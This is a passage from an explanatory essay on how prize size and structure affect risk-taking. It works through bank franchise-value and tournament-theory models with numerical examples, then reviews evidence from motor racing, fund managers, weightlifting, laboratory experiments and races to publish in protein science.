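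Martynova and colleagues then compared American and European banks that had more than $50 billion in assets in 2006. Banks that had been more profitable in 1995–2000 tended to lose more of their share value between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009. The relationship was steeper among banks that had grown quickly from 2001 to 2006, which is what we would expect if profitable banks had taken risks by expanding. It was also stronger among banks that had earned most of their income from interest in the 1990s, whose profits better reflect their core business. Martynova and colleagues call this an illustration, not a formal test. It doesn't adjust for other differences between banks, and share prices in a crisis reflect bad luck as well as earlier choices.

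The losses have other possible explanations. Perhaps the firms were profitable because they took risks, though the high profits at UBS and AIG came from the safer parts of their business. Perhaps they didn't understand the new investments, though firms with so much to lose should have been especially wary of what they didn't understand. Or perhaps nobody saw the danger. Martynova and colleagues reply that mortgage originators knew of the risks and that market prices partly reflected them. This is good evidence about a lender like Washington Mutual, but weaker evidence about UBS and AIG, whose managers may have believed that their investments were close to safe. If so, the size of the franchise would have made little difference.

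The mechanism may also help explain why high values of Q predicted caution among American banks before 1995 and risk-taking afterwards. Martynova and colleagues note that financial markets deepened greatly from the 1990s, which let banks build up large positions quickly. In the 1970s, a bank with a valuable charter had fewer ways to borrow against it.

More capital doesn't solve the problem in this model. The owners' own money enters the equations in exactly the same way as core profit: it gives them more to lose but also lets the bank borrow more. A limit on total borrowing does work, because it keeps the gamble too small to be worth taking. In the example, capping side investments at $22 would keep the more profitable bank safe.

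The model also implies that caution in one part of a firm is poor evidence of caution in another. In an extension of the model, the bank can make its core business safer by screening borrowers more carefully. It screens more carefully when it can make a risky side investment than when it can make only a safe one, because it needs a successful core business to raise money for the risky investment. By this argument, the deposit margins that made banks lend more carefully in the study by Duque Gabriel and colleagues could also support larger trading risks, which loan data would not show.

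### Prizes for outlasting a rival

A bank may also profit when a competitor fails, because it can take over the failed bank's customers and charge more with less competition. This prize instead discourages risk-taking. *Last bank standing* (Perotti and Suarez, 2002) models banks whose charter value depends on future competition. If the government lets solvent banks take over failed ones, the survivors earn larger rents, so each bank has another reason to stay solvent.

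Suppose each of two banks has a future worth $60 million if both survive and $120 million if it is the only survivor. Gambling would add $6.5 million to a bank's expected profit this year but carries a 10 percent chance of ruin. If its rival plays safe, gambling costs the bank $6 million in expected future profit (10 percent of $60 million), so it gambles. If its rival gambles, the bank's future is worth an expected $66 million (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 120). Gambling would then cost it $6.6 million, so it plays safe.

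Perotti and Suarez call such decisions strategic substitutes, meaning that each bank has less reason to gamble the more its rivals do. In the example, the prize for surviving reduces the number of banks that gamble from two to one. Without it, a bank's future would be worth $60 million whatever happened to its rival, and both banks would gamble. The prize doesn't make both banks safe, because a bank that never gambles won't fail, which leaves its rival no prize to gain by staying safe.

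A bank whose rival gambles has a stronger incentive to play safe if the two gambles would fail together, for instance because both banks would lend to the same property developers. If it gambled too, it could never be the only survivor. Playing safe would still be worth $66 million, while gambling would be worth 6.5 + 0.9 × 60, or $60.5 million. That difference of $5.5 million compares with only $0.1 million when the gambles fail independently.

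Changing one rule in the ferry example shows the contrast with a race. Suppose the government promises the second crossing to a company chosen by lottery from those that have had no serious accident in five years. The licence is still worth $40 million, but skipping inspections no longer improves the chance of getting it. An accident would now also destroy the company's chance at the second licence, so its chosen risk falls from 11 percent to zero. A larger prize strengthens the reason for caution when companies qualify by avoiding accidents, but can weaken it when they have to race for the prize.

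This difference also matters for whether governments should protect banks from competition. In the 2001 version of *Last bank standing*, having few competitors today does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it. A temporary rise in concentration after a bank fails is very effective at reducing such lending, because only surviving banks can benefit. The government can later restore competition by admitting new banks. The result about having few competitors today is hard to reconcile with Gan's evidence from Texas, where thrifts with few local competitors were less likely to gamble, but that evidence doesn't undermine the result about temporary concentration.

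Some evidence suggests that survivors gain. The second chapter of the dissertation *Essays on Bank Competition and Regulation* compares banks whose branch networks partly overlap and finds that the failure of a bank's peers makes it less likely to fail. That fits the idea that survivors pick up valuable business, but it doesn't show that banks had been more careful beforehand in the hope of getting it.

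Large banks may also benefit from outlasting their rivals without being careful. According to the research abstract quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *Survival of the Biggest*, a country's five largest banks usually gain market share in a banking crisis, even though they tend to take more risk beforehand and lose more equity. The abstract links their survival to more frequent government rescues and to depositors who react more slowly to losses. A rival's failure still makes a big bank's future more valuable, but gambling does little to endanger that future if the bank expects a rescue.

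### Rents and carelessness in new financial products

High profits and high risk can also appear together when nobody is competing for a prize. In *Innovations, Rents and Risk*, Biais, Rochet and Woolley (2010) considered investors who hire managers to run a new kind of investment, such as securities built from pools of mortgages. Nobody knows at first whether the innovation is sound. Investors also can't see whether a manager checks the assets properly or relies on ready-made credit ratings, so they pay the manager a bonus only if the investment succeeds.

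The bonus has to be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose skipping the checks saves a manager $1 worth of effort but raises the chance of failure by 16 percentage points. A bonus of $6.25 is then just enough, because 16 percent of $6.25 is $1. After several good years, managers come to believe that the innovation is sound and that skipping the checks does less harm. If they think skipping them raises the chance of failure by only 12 points, the bonus must rise to $8.33. Eventually investors find it cheaper to stop paying for care and accept more defaults.

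In this model, investors pay managers rents to keep them careful, just as rents keep the firm honest in Klein and Leffler. Default risk rises when investors are no longer willing to pay those rents. Biais and colleagues therefore regard very large rents in finance as an early warning of a crisis, even though the rents had been keeping managers careful.

Biais and colleagues also chose numbers to reproduce the boom and bust in the American subprime mortgage market. In their calibration, investors stop paying for care in 2005. Default rates are between 0 and 6 percent before then and between 12 and 28 percent afterwards. Because the numbers were chosen to match the market, the close fit shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't test it against other explanations.

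The later paper *Dynamics of Innovation and Risk* (Biais, Rochet and Woolley, 2015) models who enters the industry. Some managers can control risk with little effort, and others find it hard. At first, only the careful ones find the new activity worthwhile. As good years pass and a crash seems less likely, careless managers can make money too, so they enter. The industry's growth speeds up just as its standards begin to fall, and the longer the boom lasts, the greater the losses if a crash comes.

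Growing confidence during the boom both raises rents and lowers standards, so the rise in rents doesn't cause the fall in standards. Both would happen even if investors could see what every manager did. When investors can't see this, they may have to offer careful and careless managers the same contract. Careless managers then earn more than they contribute, at the expense of careful ones, and too many careless managers enter. The industry becomes larger and riskier than it would be if investors could tell the managers apart.

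Neither model has a winner, and managers in these models don't take risks to beat anyone. The models support the broader point that profits from a risky activity can rise together with the danger, but they don't show that a bigger prize makes a given firm take more risk. Pay and failures may rise together in an industry because firms are gambling for a prize, or because the industry has attracted people who don't check what they buy. Biais and colleagues conclude that supervisors should look hardest at risk controls while an innovative industry is growing fast and its record still looks good. That conclusion holds in the second case and is reasonable in the first.

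## Why contests that pay only the winner favour gambles

A company may triple a vice-president's salary on the day it makes that person president. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, argued that the person's skills did not triple that day, and that the president's salary is a prize that gives every junior executive a reason to work hard for years. In their model, which founded tournament theory, contestants choose only how hard to work. Later economists also let contestants choose how much risk to take, and found that a contest with a single prize often rewards gambling.

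### Pay by rank

Two workers compete for a larger prize, *W*₁, and a smaller one, *W*₂. Each worker's output is the sum of effort and luck, and whoever produces more gets *W*₁, whatever the margin. In equilibrium, each worker chooses the effort µ at which

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The left side is the cost of one more unit of effort. On the right, *W*₁ − *W*₂ is the gap between the two prizes, and *g*(0) is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when the two workers are level. Effort therefore depends on this gap rather than on the size of each prize. Adding $10,000 to both prizes would attract more people to the contest but wouldn't make anyone in it work harder.

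Workers also have less reason to put in effort when luck plays a larger part in the contest. Suppose the prize gap is $20,000 and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of results fall within 10 points of the average. One more point of effort then raises the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth $564. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same effort raises the chance by only 1.4 percentage points, which is worth $282.

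Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers could not influence the spread of their luck. Hvide dropped this assumption.

### How extra spread can save effort

*Less Risk, More Effort*, by Jacober and Santos-Pinto, presents a two-stage version of the argument. Both contestants first choose a narrow or a wide spread. Each then sees the other's choice and decides how hard to work. The table continues the example above, with standard deviations of 10 or 20 and an effort cost of $10 times the square of µ.

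| Standard deviations | Extra chance of winning from one more point of effort | Effort of each contestant | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 2.8 percentage points | 28.2 | $7,958 |
| One 10, one 20 | 1.8 percentage points | 17.8 | $3,183 |
| Both 20 | 1.4 percentage points | 14.1 | $1,989 |

When both contestants choose a spread of 10, each spends $7,958 on effort and wins half the time. If one switches to 20, luck matters more and both reduce their effort by the same amount. Each still wins half the time, but the one who switched spends $4,775 less. The other can then save a further $1,194 by switching too. The wider spread is cheaper whatever the rival does, so both choose it, and the organiser gets half the effort for the same prize money.

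The contestants gamble because it spares them both an exhausting competition, not because it makes either of them more likely to win. The size of the gap doesn't affect this choice. With a gap of $10,000, every cost in the table would fall by three-quarters, but the wide spread would still cost the least.

The argument requires each contestant to see the other's spread, at least when spreads have an upper limit. In this example, hiding the choices changes the result, contrary to what Jacober and Santos-Pinto maintain. If both contestants have a spread of 20 and one secretly switches to 10, the rival has no reason to react. The one who switched can then raise their effort from 14.1 points to 17.6 and gain about $135.

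Hvide suggested that excessive risk-taking might help to explain why companies so rarely pay executives according to how they do against their rivals. As a remedy, Hvide proposed giving the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output. Contestants then take little risk, because an extreme result, good or bad, would lose them the prize. They also work harder, because luck matters less and effort matters more. Hvide thought this might be why some workplaces have norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

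Whether an organiser would want this remedy depends on the purpose of the contest. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive design. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) describe the entrants in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. *Cycloped* was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, might have achieved unprecedented power but could also have failed spectacularly. The winner was *Rocket*, a steam locomotive with several recent innovations. A railway that needs only one good design benefits when some entrants gamble, so a prize for the most moderate locomotive would have defeated the purpose of the trials.

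Kim and colleagues also cast doubt on Hvide's finding of low effort. In their model, contestants can add any gamble to their effort as long as their average output stays the same and output never falls below zero. This floor gives gamblers a reason to work, because a contestant with an average of 20 can take an even chance of 40 or nothing, while one with an average of 25 can try for 50 at the same odds.

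Suppose three contestants compete for $30,000 in prizes and effort costs the same as before. Each puts in 22.4 points of effort on average, whether the winner takes all the money or the top two share it equally. But scores range from zero to about 67 if the winner takes everything, and only to about 34 if the top two share. With other kinds of cost, paying only the winner can produce more effort than sharing the money. Kim and colleagues found that it maximised effort for a wide variety of cost functions.

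In the same example, a larger prize widens the spread only because contestants work harder. If the winner's prize rises from $30,000 to $120,000, effort doubles to 44.7 points and the highest possible score doubles to about 134. Contestants take the same risk as before relative to their average output.

In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) models contestants who can choose any probability distribution of output, at a cost. For a broad class of cost functions, more unequal prizes raise average output and also make output riskier. So the low effort in Hvide's model probably comes from its particular assumptions, while the link between unequal prizes and riskier output holds much more generally.

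### Ten contestants and one prize

The simplest example of why paying only the winner favours gambles is a contest in which effort is fixed. Each of ten contestants can play safe and score 100, or take a gamble that is equally likely to score 150 or 40, an average of 95. The top score wins the prize, and contestants who tie draw lots.

If all ten play safe, each has a 10 percent chance of winning. A contestant who gambles while the other nine play safe wins whenever the gamble succeeds, which is 50 percent of the time. Losing badly is no worse for the gambler than losing narrowly, as it was for the racing driver with the untested tyre.

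Playing safe becomes even less attractive when others gamble. If all nine rivals gamble, a safe score of 100 wins only if every one of them fails, which happens once in 512 contests. Gambling raises a contestant's chance of winning back to 10 percent, so all ten gamble. Their average score drops from 100 to 95, and each has the same chance of winning as when everyone played safe. But the best score is almost always 150, which would please an organiser who cares only about the best result.

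So far the size of the prize has not mattered. A 50 percent chance of winning is better than a 10 percent chance whether the prize is $1,000 or $1 million. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Winning ways*. When contestants can choose any gamble with a given average, multiplying every prize by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the risks they take.

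The size of the prize starts to matter when failure costs something outside the contest, such as an injury or a lost job. Let *W* be the prize and *L* the cost of a failed gamble. Against nine safe rivals, gambling adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning *W* and brings a 50 percent chance of losing *L*. It pays if

$$0.4\,W > 0.5\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad W > 1.25\,L$$

This cost works like the ferry company's existing licence, which the company also had to weigh against a prize. When contestants face such a cost, a larger prize leads more of them to gamble. The first to gamble gains the most, because later ones may have to share the top score with others who succeed, so each additional contestant needs a larger prize to take the gamble.

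| Prize | Contestants who gamble in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 × *L* | 0 |
| 2 × *L* | 3 |
| 3 × *L* | 5 |
| 4 × *L* | 7 |
| 6 × *L* | 10 |

The more contestants there are, the smaller the prize needed to make gambling worthwhile. In a contest of *n* people in which everyone else plays safe, gambling pays if *W* is more than *nL*/(*n* − 2). The prize has to exceed 3*L* with three contestants, but only about 1.02*L* with 100. With two, gambling never pays, because each already has a 50 percent chance of winning. Fang and colleagues found more generally that adding entrants without adding prizes for them always widens the spread of results.

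Gambling can spread through a population even if nobody does these calculations. An old conjecture holds that contests such as patent races lead to the survival of risk-takers and the extinction of the cautious. In many species, a winner-take-all contest determines which males reproduce, so the same reasoning suggests males will evolve to take risks. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) uses an evolutionary model to examine how far this is true.

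The ten-contestant example fits the conjecture, because a gambler is always more likely to win than a safe player, whatever the mix of the two. Gamblers would therefore take over if winners' offspring copied them. But this depends on the gamble's best result being higher than the safe score. A gamble that scored either 90 or 40 would also be risky, but it would never beat a safe 100.

### How many contestants win

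If the rule changes so that nine of the ten contestants win a prize and only the lowest scorer misses out, each has a 90 percent chance of a prize when all ten play safe. A contestant who gambles while the others play safe has only a 50 percent chance, so the gamble that was clearly worth taking when one contestant won is now a mistake.

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, found that when fewer than half of the contestants win, each improves their chances by taking more risk, whatever the others do. When more than half win, taking less risk is better. Suppose everyone's score follows the same bell curve around 100. Finishing in the top tenth takes a score well above 100, which a contestant who widens their spread will reach more often. Staying out of the bottom tenth takes only a score somewhat below 100, and a wider spread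 makes it easier to fall short.

Gaba and colleagues also considered how closely contestants' results move together. When there are few prizes, a contestant has a better chance of winning by betting differently from the others. Suppose nine contestants score 150 if the oil price rises and 40 if it falls. A tenth who makes the same bet always ties with them and has a 10 percent chance of winning the only prize. Betting on a fall is just as risky, but the tenth contestant then wins alone half the time. If there are nine prizes, making the same bet as the others is better, because it gives a 90 percent chance of a prize, compared with 50 percent for the opposite bet.

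The threshold of one-half depends on which gambles are available. Fang and colleagues point out that it comes from models in which good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large. In their own model, contestants can choose lopsided gambles, such as a small chance of a huge score. These contestants always take some risk but never as much as they could, and the share of winners determines which kind of risk they take.

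We can apply their formula to ten contestants who must each average 100 and can't score below zero. If only one wins, scores range up to 1,000, but half of the contestants score less than 2. Each accepts a high chance of scoring almost nothing in return for a small chance of a very high score. If nine win, the highest possible score is 111. More than three-quarters of contestants score above 100, and the rest score lower, occasionally much lower. These contestants also gamble, but they accept a small chance of a very low score in return for a high chance of scoring slightly above average.

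### Ruin and last place

A fund manager could produce the first of these patterns by betting until the fund was either very large or nearly empty. Christian Seel and Philipp Strack modelled such a contest in 2013. Each player makes a long series of small bets in private and can stop at any time, but must stop if the money runs out. The player who finishes with the most money wins. If the bets are fair, the players have the same choice of gambles as in the model of Fang and colleagues.

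A player who finishes with nothing gets the same as one who finishes a close second, so the possibility of ruin does little to discourage players in this contest. They may gamble even when the bets lose money on average. Seel and Strack found that expected losses were greatest when the odds were only slightly unfavourable. When the odds are worse, each bet loses more on average, but players also stop sooner.

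In Scott Gilpatric's 2009 model of contests with both rewards and penalties, an organiser can curb excessive risk-taking by penalising whoever comes last. Suppose the lowest scorer in the ten-contestant example pays a fine. Against nine safe rivals, gambling raises both the chance of winning and the chance of coming last from 10 to 50 percent, so it pays only if the prize is larger than the fine.

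Raising the last-place prize can encourage risk-taking, even when the money comes out of the winner's prize. Fang and colleagues explain this using "real gains", the amounts by which the other prizes exceed the last-place prize. If three contestants compete for prizes of $60,000, $20,000 and nothing, the winner's real gain is three times the runner-up's. Moving $10,000 from first place to last makes the prizes $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The real gains are then $40,000 and $10,000, so the winner's is four times the runner-up's, although the prizes look more equal. Contestants with an average score of 100 would respond by widening their range of scores from 0–225 to 0–240.

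This doesn't happen in a contest that pays one prize to the winner and the same smaller amount to everyone else. Raising the losers' payments doesn't change the spread of scores, because the winner is still the only contestant who gets more than the others. But the smaller gap between winning and losing makes contestants less willing to risk a loss outside the contest. In the example with *L*, if every loser receives *B*, gambling is worthwhile only if *W* − *B* exceeds 1.25*L*.

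### Leaders and laggards

Contestants who are ahead usually want less spread in their results than those who are behind. Jacober and Santos-Pinto credit a 1986 paper by Stephen Bronars with first analysing spread as a strategic choice. In the contest it analyses, the trailing player gambles to catch up and the leader plays safe.

With two contestants, we need only consider the spread of the difference between their scores. Suppose one contestant leads by 10 points and the difference has a standard deviation of 10. The leader wins about 84 percent of the time. If either contestant's gambling raises the standard deviation to 20, the leader wins only 69 percent of the time, and the laggard's chance nearly doubles from 16 to 31 percent. The leader can't offset the other's gambling by playing safe. If neither leads, each wins half the time at any spread, so gambling doesn't improve the chances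 of the equal rivals in Hvide's model and benefits them only by letting them put in less effort.

Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, likewise found that a contestant with low average ability, a large handicap or poor results in earlier rounds should maximise variability, while one in a strong position should minimise it. For contestants between these extremes, an intermediate level is sometimes best.

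Jacober and Santos-Pinto found that when two contestants differ only slightly in ability, the favourite may gamble too, because the effort it saves is worth more than the small advantage it puts at risk. As the difference grows, the favourite switches to playing safe while the underdog still gambles.

In 2003, Luís Cabral extended the reasoning to research and development. In his model, firms in a long-running race repeatedly choose between a steady technology and one with more variable results. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard chooses the variable one. A firm's willingness to take risks can therefore change as the firm gains or loses the lead, even if the prize stays the same.

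### Risk aversion and overconfidence

The examples so far assume that contestants care only about their average payoff, but most people dislike risk. Lazear and Rosen noted that risk-averse workers tend to favour overly cautious strategies. Risk aversion makes no difference, however, if a contest has one prize and contestants have nothing else at stake. The only possible results are then winning and losing, and even a very risk-averse contestant prefers a 50 percent chance of winning to a 10 percent chance.

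Risk aversion matters when a failed gamble leaves the contestant worse off than an ordinary loser. Suppose a contestant has $100,000 in savings and would lose $80,000 if the gamble failed. A contestant who cares only about the average outcome would gamble against nine safe rivals for any prize above $100,000. Economists often represent risk aversion by assuming that people value the square root of their wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A contestant with these preferences would need a prize of about $186,000, nearly twice as much.

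Jacober and Santos-Pinto found that overconfidence can make contestants more cautious. In their model, two equally able contestants each overestimate their own ability, so each believes they are the favourite. If the bias is small, they choose a wide spread of possible results to save effort, as contestants who judged their ability accurately would, but if it is large, they choose a narrow spread to protect the lead they wrongly think they have.

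In their numerical example, contestants choose between standard deviations of 2 and 4. Those who judge their ability correctly choose 4. Those who overestimate it by one point choose 2 and put in about 84 percent more effort, because effort counts for more when luck matters less. If they overestimate it by more than about 3.3 points, they still choose 2 but work less than accurate contestants, because each thinks they have nearly won. So two equally matched rivals may behave quite differently depending on whether they think the contest is close, whatever the size of the prize.

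## What sport, finance, science and laboratory contests show

Tournament theory predicts that unequal prizes encourage gambling, and that a larger prize does too when a contestant whose gamble fails loses something outside the contest. Testing either prediction requires contests that differ in their prizes. Some researchers have compared races with different amounts of prize money, or experiments that divide the money differently. Many others have compared contestants who are ahead with those who are behind. Because these contestants compete for the same prize, the comparison can show whether those who are behind gamble more, but not how changing the prize would affect gambling.

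### Prize money and accidents in motor racing

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the main American stock car series. For each race, they measured the payoff gap as the average prize of the top 20 finishers minus the average prize of everyone else. It ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000. They couldn't observe how much risk each driver took, so they counted caution laps, which are run at reduced speed without overtaking while crews clear the track. The average race had about 38.

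Across all 28 races, the size of the gap made no difference to the number of caution laps. Becker and Huselid then allowed the relationship to change at a gap of about $14,000, one standard deviation above the average. Each extra $1,000 was associated with about 5.5 fewer caution laps below that point and about 4.5 more above it, an increase of more than 10 percent. Drivers seem to have taken more care as prizes rose from low to moderate, and less care when prizes became very large.

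The evidence for the second half of that pattern is thin. All but three of the races had gaps between $8,000 and $13,000, so the estimated rise in accidents depends on the other three. The estimate also is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Becker and Huselid had left out Daytona, the season's richest and most prestigious race, and the effect shrank considerably when they included it. They advise readers to treat the result very cautiously.

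The evidence on performance was better because the data tracked 44 drivers from race to race. Drivers did better as the prize gap grew, but only until it reached its average of about $11,000. Beyond that, a larger gap brought almost no improvement. Drivers already going as fast as their cars allow can perhaps respond to a bigger prize only by taking more chances. That would explain why accidents rose at the point where performance stopped improving, but three races are too few to establish this.

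In *Prize Structure and Performance*, Frick and Humphreys (2011) collected the results of all 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009. A one-standard-deviation increase in the spread of prizes raised the winner's average speed by about 2.5 miles per hour, from a typical 118. Unequal prizes seem to make races faster. It is harder to say whether they also make races more dangerous, because Frick and Humphreys adjusted for the number of caution flags in each race, which removes most of the effect of accidents from the comparison. Their records include the number of caution laps, so someone could repeat Becker and Huselid's safety test on about 40 times as many races.

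Race prizes are also only part of what a NASCAR driver can win or lose. Drivers earn points in every race towards a season-long championship, which in 2007 paid $7.3 million to the winner and $3.2 million to the runner-up. Sponsors pay to have their logos on cars that stay visible on the track. A driver who crashes loses points and exposure, and the prospect of that loss restrains drivers much as the existing licence restrained the ferry company. Compared with that loss, a few thousand dollars more for a good finish may be too little to change how anyone drives.

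Evidence from Formula One, where the championship itself is the main prize, fits this explanation. According to Greve's summary of a 2018 study by Henning Piezunka and colleagues, drivers of similar age and status collided especially often, and more so when both stood high in the championship and the season was nearly over. The stakes are greatest then, but drivers fighting for the same places also meet on the track more often, so the stakes may not be the only cause.

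### Pay gaps between executives and between funds

In 2012 Omesh Kini and Ryan Williams examined promotion contests inside American companies. They treated the pay gap between the chief executive and the executives just below as the prize for promotion. Companies with wider gaps had more volatile results, spent more on research and development, and borrowed more. In 2018 Jeffrey Coles, Zhichuan Li and Albert Wang extended the idea to contests between companies, in which a chief executive may win a better-paid job at a similar firm. Companies tended to be riskier the further their chief executive's pay fell below that of the best-paid peers. This link was stronger where chief executives could change jobs more easily, as we would expect if they were competing for those jobs.

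Both results agree with the theory, but companies don't set pay at random. A company with risky plans may pay its chief executive more because the job is harder, and its results would then be volatile even if the pay gap had no effect on the executives below. Both studies used statistical methods to address this, but the methods depend on finding something that affects pay gaps and has no other effect on risk. The studies also mostly measure risk by how widely outcomes could vary. Spending more on research widens that range, and shareholders may welcome it.

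Mutual funds compete for investors' money, and investors reward top-ranked funds far more strongly than they punish lower-ranked ones. Fang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kim which found that this difference shrank between 2000 and 2008, and that funds took less risk over the same period. This is a rare case in which the prizes in a real contest became more equal. But it is weak evidence that more equal prizes reduce risk-taking, because the two trends were observed in only one period, which included a stock market crash that could have affected both.

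### Experiments that change the prizes

In a laboratory, researchers can assign prizes at random. To test their theory, Fang and colleagues had each subject use an on-screen tool to choose the probabilities of different scores. Subjects could spread their scores as widely as they liked as long as the average stayed the same, and the computer then drew a score from their distribution.

When the top prizes were much larger than the others, subjects accepted a high chance of a poor score in return for a small chance of a very good one. When most contestants won and only a few missed out, they did the reverse. Tilting the prizes further towards the top widened the spread of scores, and so did adding contestants without adding prizes. The theory also predicts a wider spread when several small contests are merged into a large one with the same share of winners. This didn't happen, but no significant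 result went against the theory.

The experiment gives good evidence that unequal prizes cause people to choose riskier distributions, because only the prizes differed between the groups. But subjects whose gambles failed lost only the prize, so the experiment tests whether people choose a wider spread of outcomes and leaves out any losses a failed gamble causes outside the contest.

Fang and colleagues assume that contestants gamble because gambling improves their chances. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, studied whether people also gamble when it doesn't help them. They varied how competitive their tournaments were, but the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10 percent of subjects chose that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took even more risk as the game went on.

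Eriksen and Kvaløy found that subjects took less risk when they faced fewer competitors or could not see what each round's winner had done. The second result suggests that seeing winners' choices misled subjects. When many people gamble, each round's winner is likely to be someone whose gamble succeeded, so subjects who see only that person's choice learn little about the gambles that failed. A contest could therefore encourage more risk than tournament theory predicts.

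Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, also found that information about rivals mattered. Their subjects had to trade off care against speed. Subjects saw 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green, and had to say which colour was more common. They could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before answering, and had 100 turns to use in each block of the game. Their score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

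A player who turns over all 15 cards is always right but can do this only six times, with ten turns left for one more attempt, and scores about 6.6 on average. Turning over only five cards allows 20 attempts and raises the average score to about 8.3, even though the player is right only about 71 percent of the time. Hurrying therefore increases both the average score and the spread of scores.

Brookins and colleagues paid some subjects for their own score and others for how they did against four rivals. The competitive groups took significantly less risk than those paid for their own score when subjects knew nothing about one another, but more when they received information about one another. Subjects in the competitive groups also took more risk as they saw the gap between their own and their rivals' scores grow, but they did not imitate the strategies they saw.

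This experiment compares being in a contest with not being in one, so it doesn't show the effect of a larger prize. It does show that competition alone need not make people careless. Contestants may play safe when they can't see their rivals, but take more risks in the same contest once they learn that someone else is ahead.

### Contestants who are behind

Much of the evidence on rank comes from mutual funds. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that had done badly by midyear tended to increase their portfolios' risk in the second half more than funds that had done well. This looked like clear evidence that lagging managers were gambling to catch up before the annual rankings came out.

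Later research weakened the case. Jeffrey Busse repeated the test in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns and found that the pattern disappeared. Monthly data give only a few observations in each half of the year, and returns in one month are partly related to those in the next, which can make risk appear to change. In a bad year, a manager near the bottom of the rankings may also care more about keeping the job than about winning. Fang and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Alexander Kempf and colleagues, who found that fear of losing their jobs restrains fund managers.

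In weightlifting, researchers can observe the risk a contestant chooses separately from the result, because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight brings a higher score but a greater chance of failure. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero used these announcements in 2012 to study how professional lifters responded to their position during a competition. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. Lifters near the top also failed more often than their ability would suggest, even though they had the most to gain from succeeding.

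A gamble helps only if success would change the outcome. This can explain why contestants far behind are cautious, despite the idea that weak contestants should gamble most. A lifter in tenth place may be unable to win a medal with any weight they could conceivably lift, so attempting more would only raise the chance of failure.

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied crashes in NASCAR's top series from 1990 to 2003. They measured how many rivals were close enough in the season's standings to overtake each driver, and how many the driver could hope to overtake. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were close behind them in the standings. Rivals close ahead mattered less. The link between crashes and rivals close behind was strongest when the standings changed little from race to race. The researchers argue that stable standings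 focus drivers' attention on the rivals ranked closest to them.

In the simplest theory, a driver who is ahead should avoid risk. The crash data suggest that this applies only to drivers with a comfortable lead. A driver whom several others might overtake next week can't protect their position by driving slowly.

Rank can also affect risk-taking when there is no prize. Brookins and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which subjects chose investments after learning how they ranked. Those behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, and those ahead preferred assets with a small chance of a large loss. They did so whether or not their pay depended on rank, which suggests they cared about their position for its own sake. Real contestants who are behind may therefore take some risks for reasons other than money.

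### The race to publish first

Scientists compete to be the first to publish a discovery, and cutting an experiment short saves time at the risk of error.

In *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017), Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti model researchers who each decide how long to develop an idea without knowing whether a rival is about to publish it. More time produces a better paper, but the first to publish gets all the credit.

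Suppose that spending six more months on a paper would raise a researcher's chance of being scooped, or beaten to publication, from zero to 30 percent. The careful paper would be worth 100 citations if it came first and nothing if it came second, so the researcher can expect 70 citations from waiting and rushes if a hasty version would be worth more than that. If the discovery is ten times as important, the threshold rises to 700 citations. In both cases, the researcher is willing to give up as much as 30 percent of the paper's value for speed.

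So a more important discovery doesn't make a researcher hurry more if the threat from rivals stays the same. The ferry company with no existing licence behaved in the same way, accepting the same risk for a prize of any size. But important discoveries also attract more rivals. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, added this step to the argument. In their model, two scientists first decide how much to invest in getting a project started, and those who succeed decide how long to work on it. A scientist who works for a time *m* expects

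$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,\bigl[\pi\,\theta_1 + (1-\pi)\,\theta_2\bigr]$$

Here *P* is the importance of the project and *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which rises with the time *m* spent on it, but at a falling rate. The chance of finishing first is π, the winner and the loser get shares θ₁ and θ₂ of the credit, and the first term reduces the value of later credit. *P* multiplies everything, so it has no direct effect on the best choice of *m*. It has an indirect effect because scientists invest more in starting important projects. Each scientist is then more likely to have a rival on the same project, and shortens the work to avoid being scooped.

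In the model, scientists also spend less time on a project when the payoff gap (the difference between θ₁ and θ₂) is wider. They do the same when rivals tend to start at about the same time, because saving a few weeks is then more likely to decide who wins (the effect of decisiveness).

### Rushed work on promising proteins

Hill and Stein tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Most researchers in their data found these structures by growing a crystal of the protein, passing X-rays through it and fitting a structural model to the resulting pattern. The archive checks how detailed the data are and how well the structural model fits them, so Hill and Stein could measure a team's care separately from the importance of its protein.

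To measure importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using what a team could have known at the start, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

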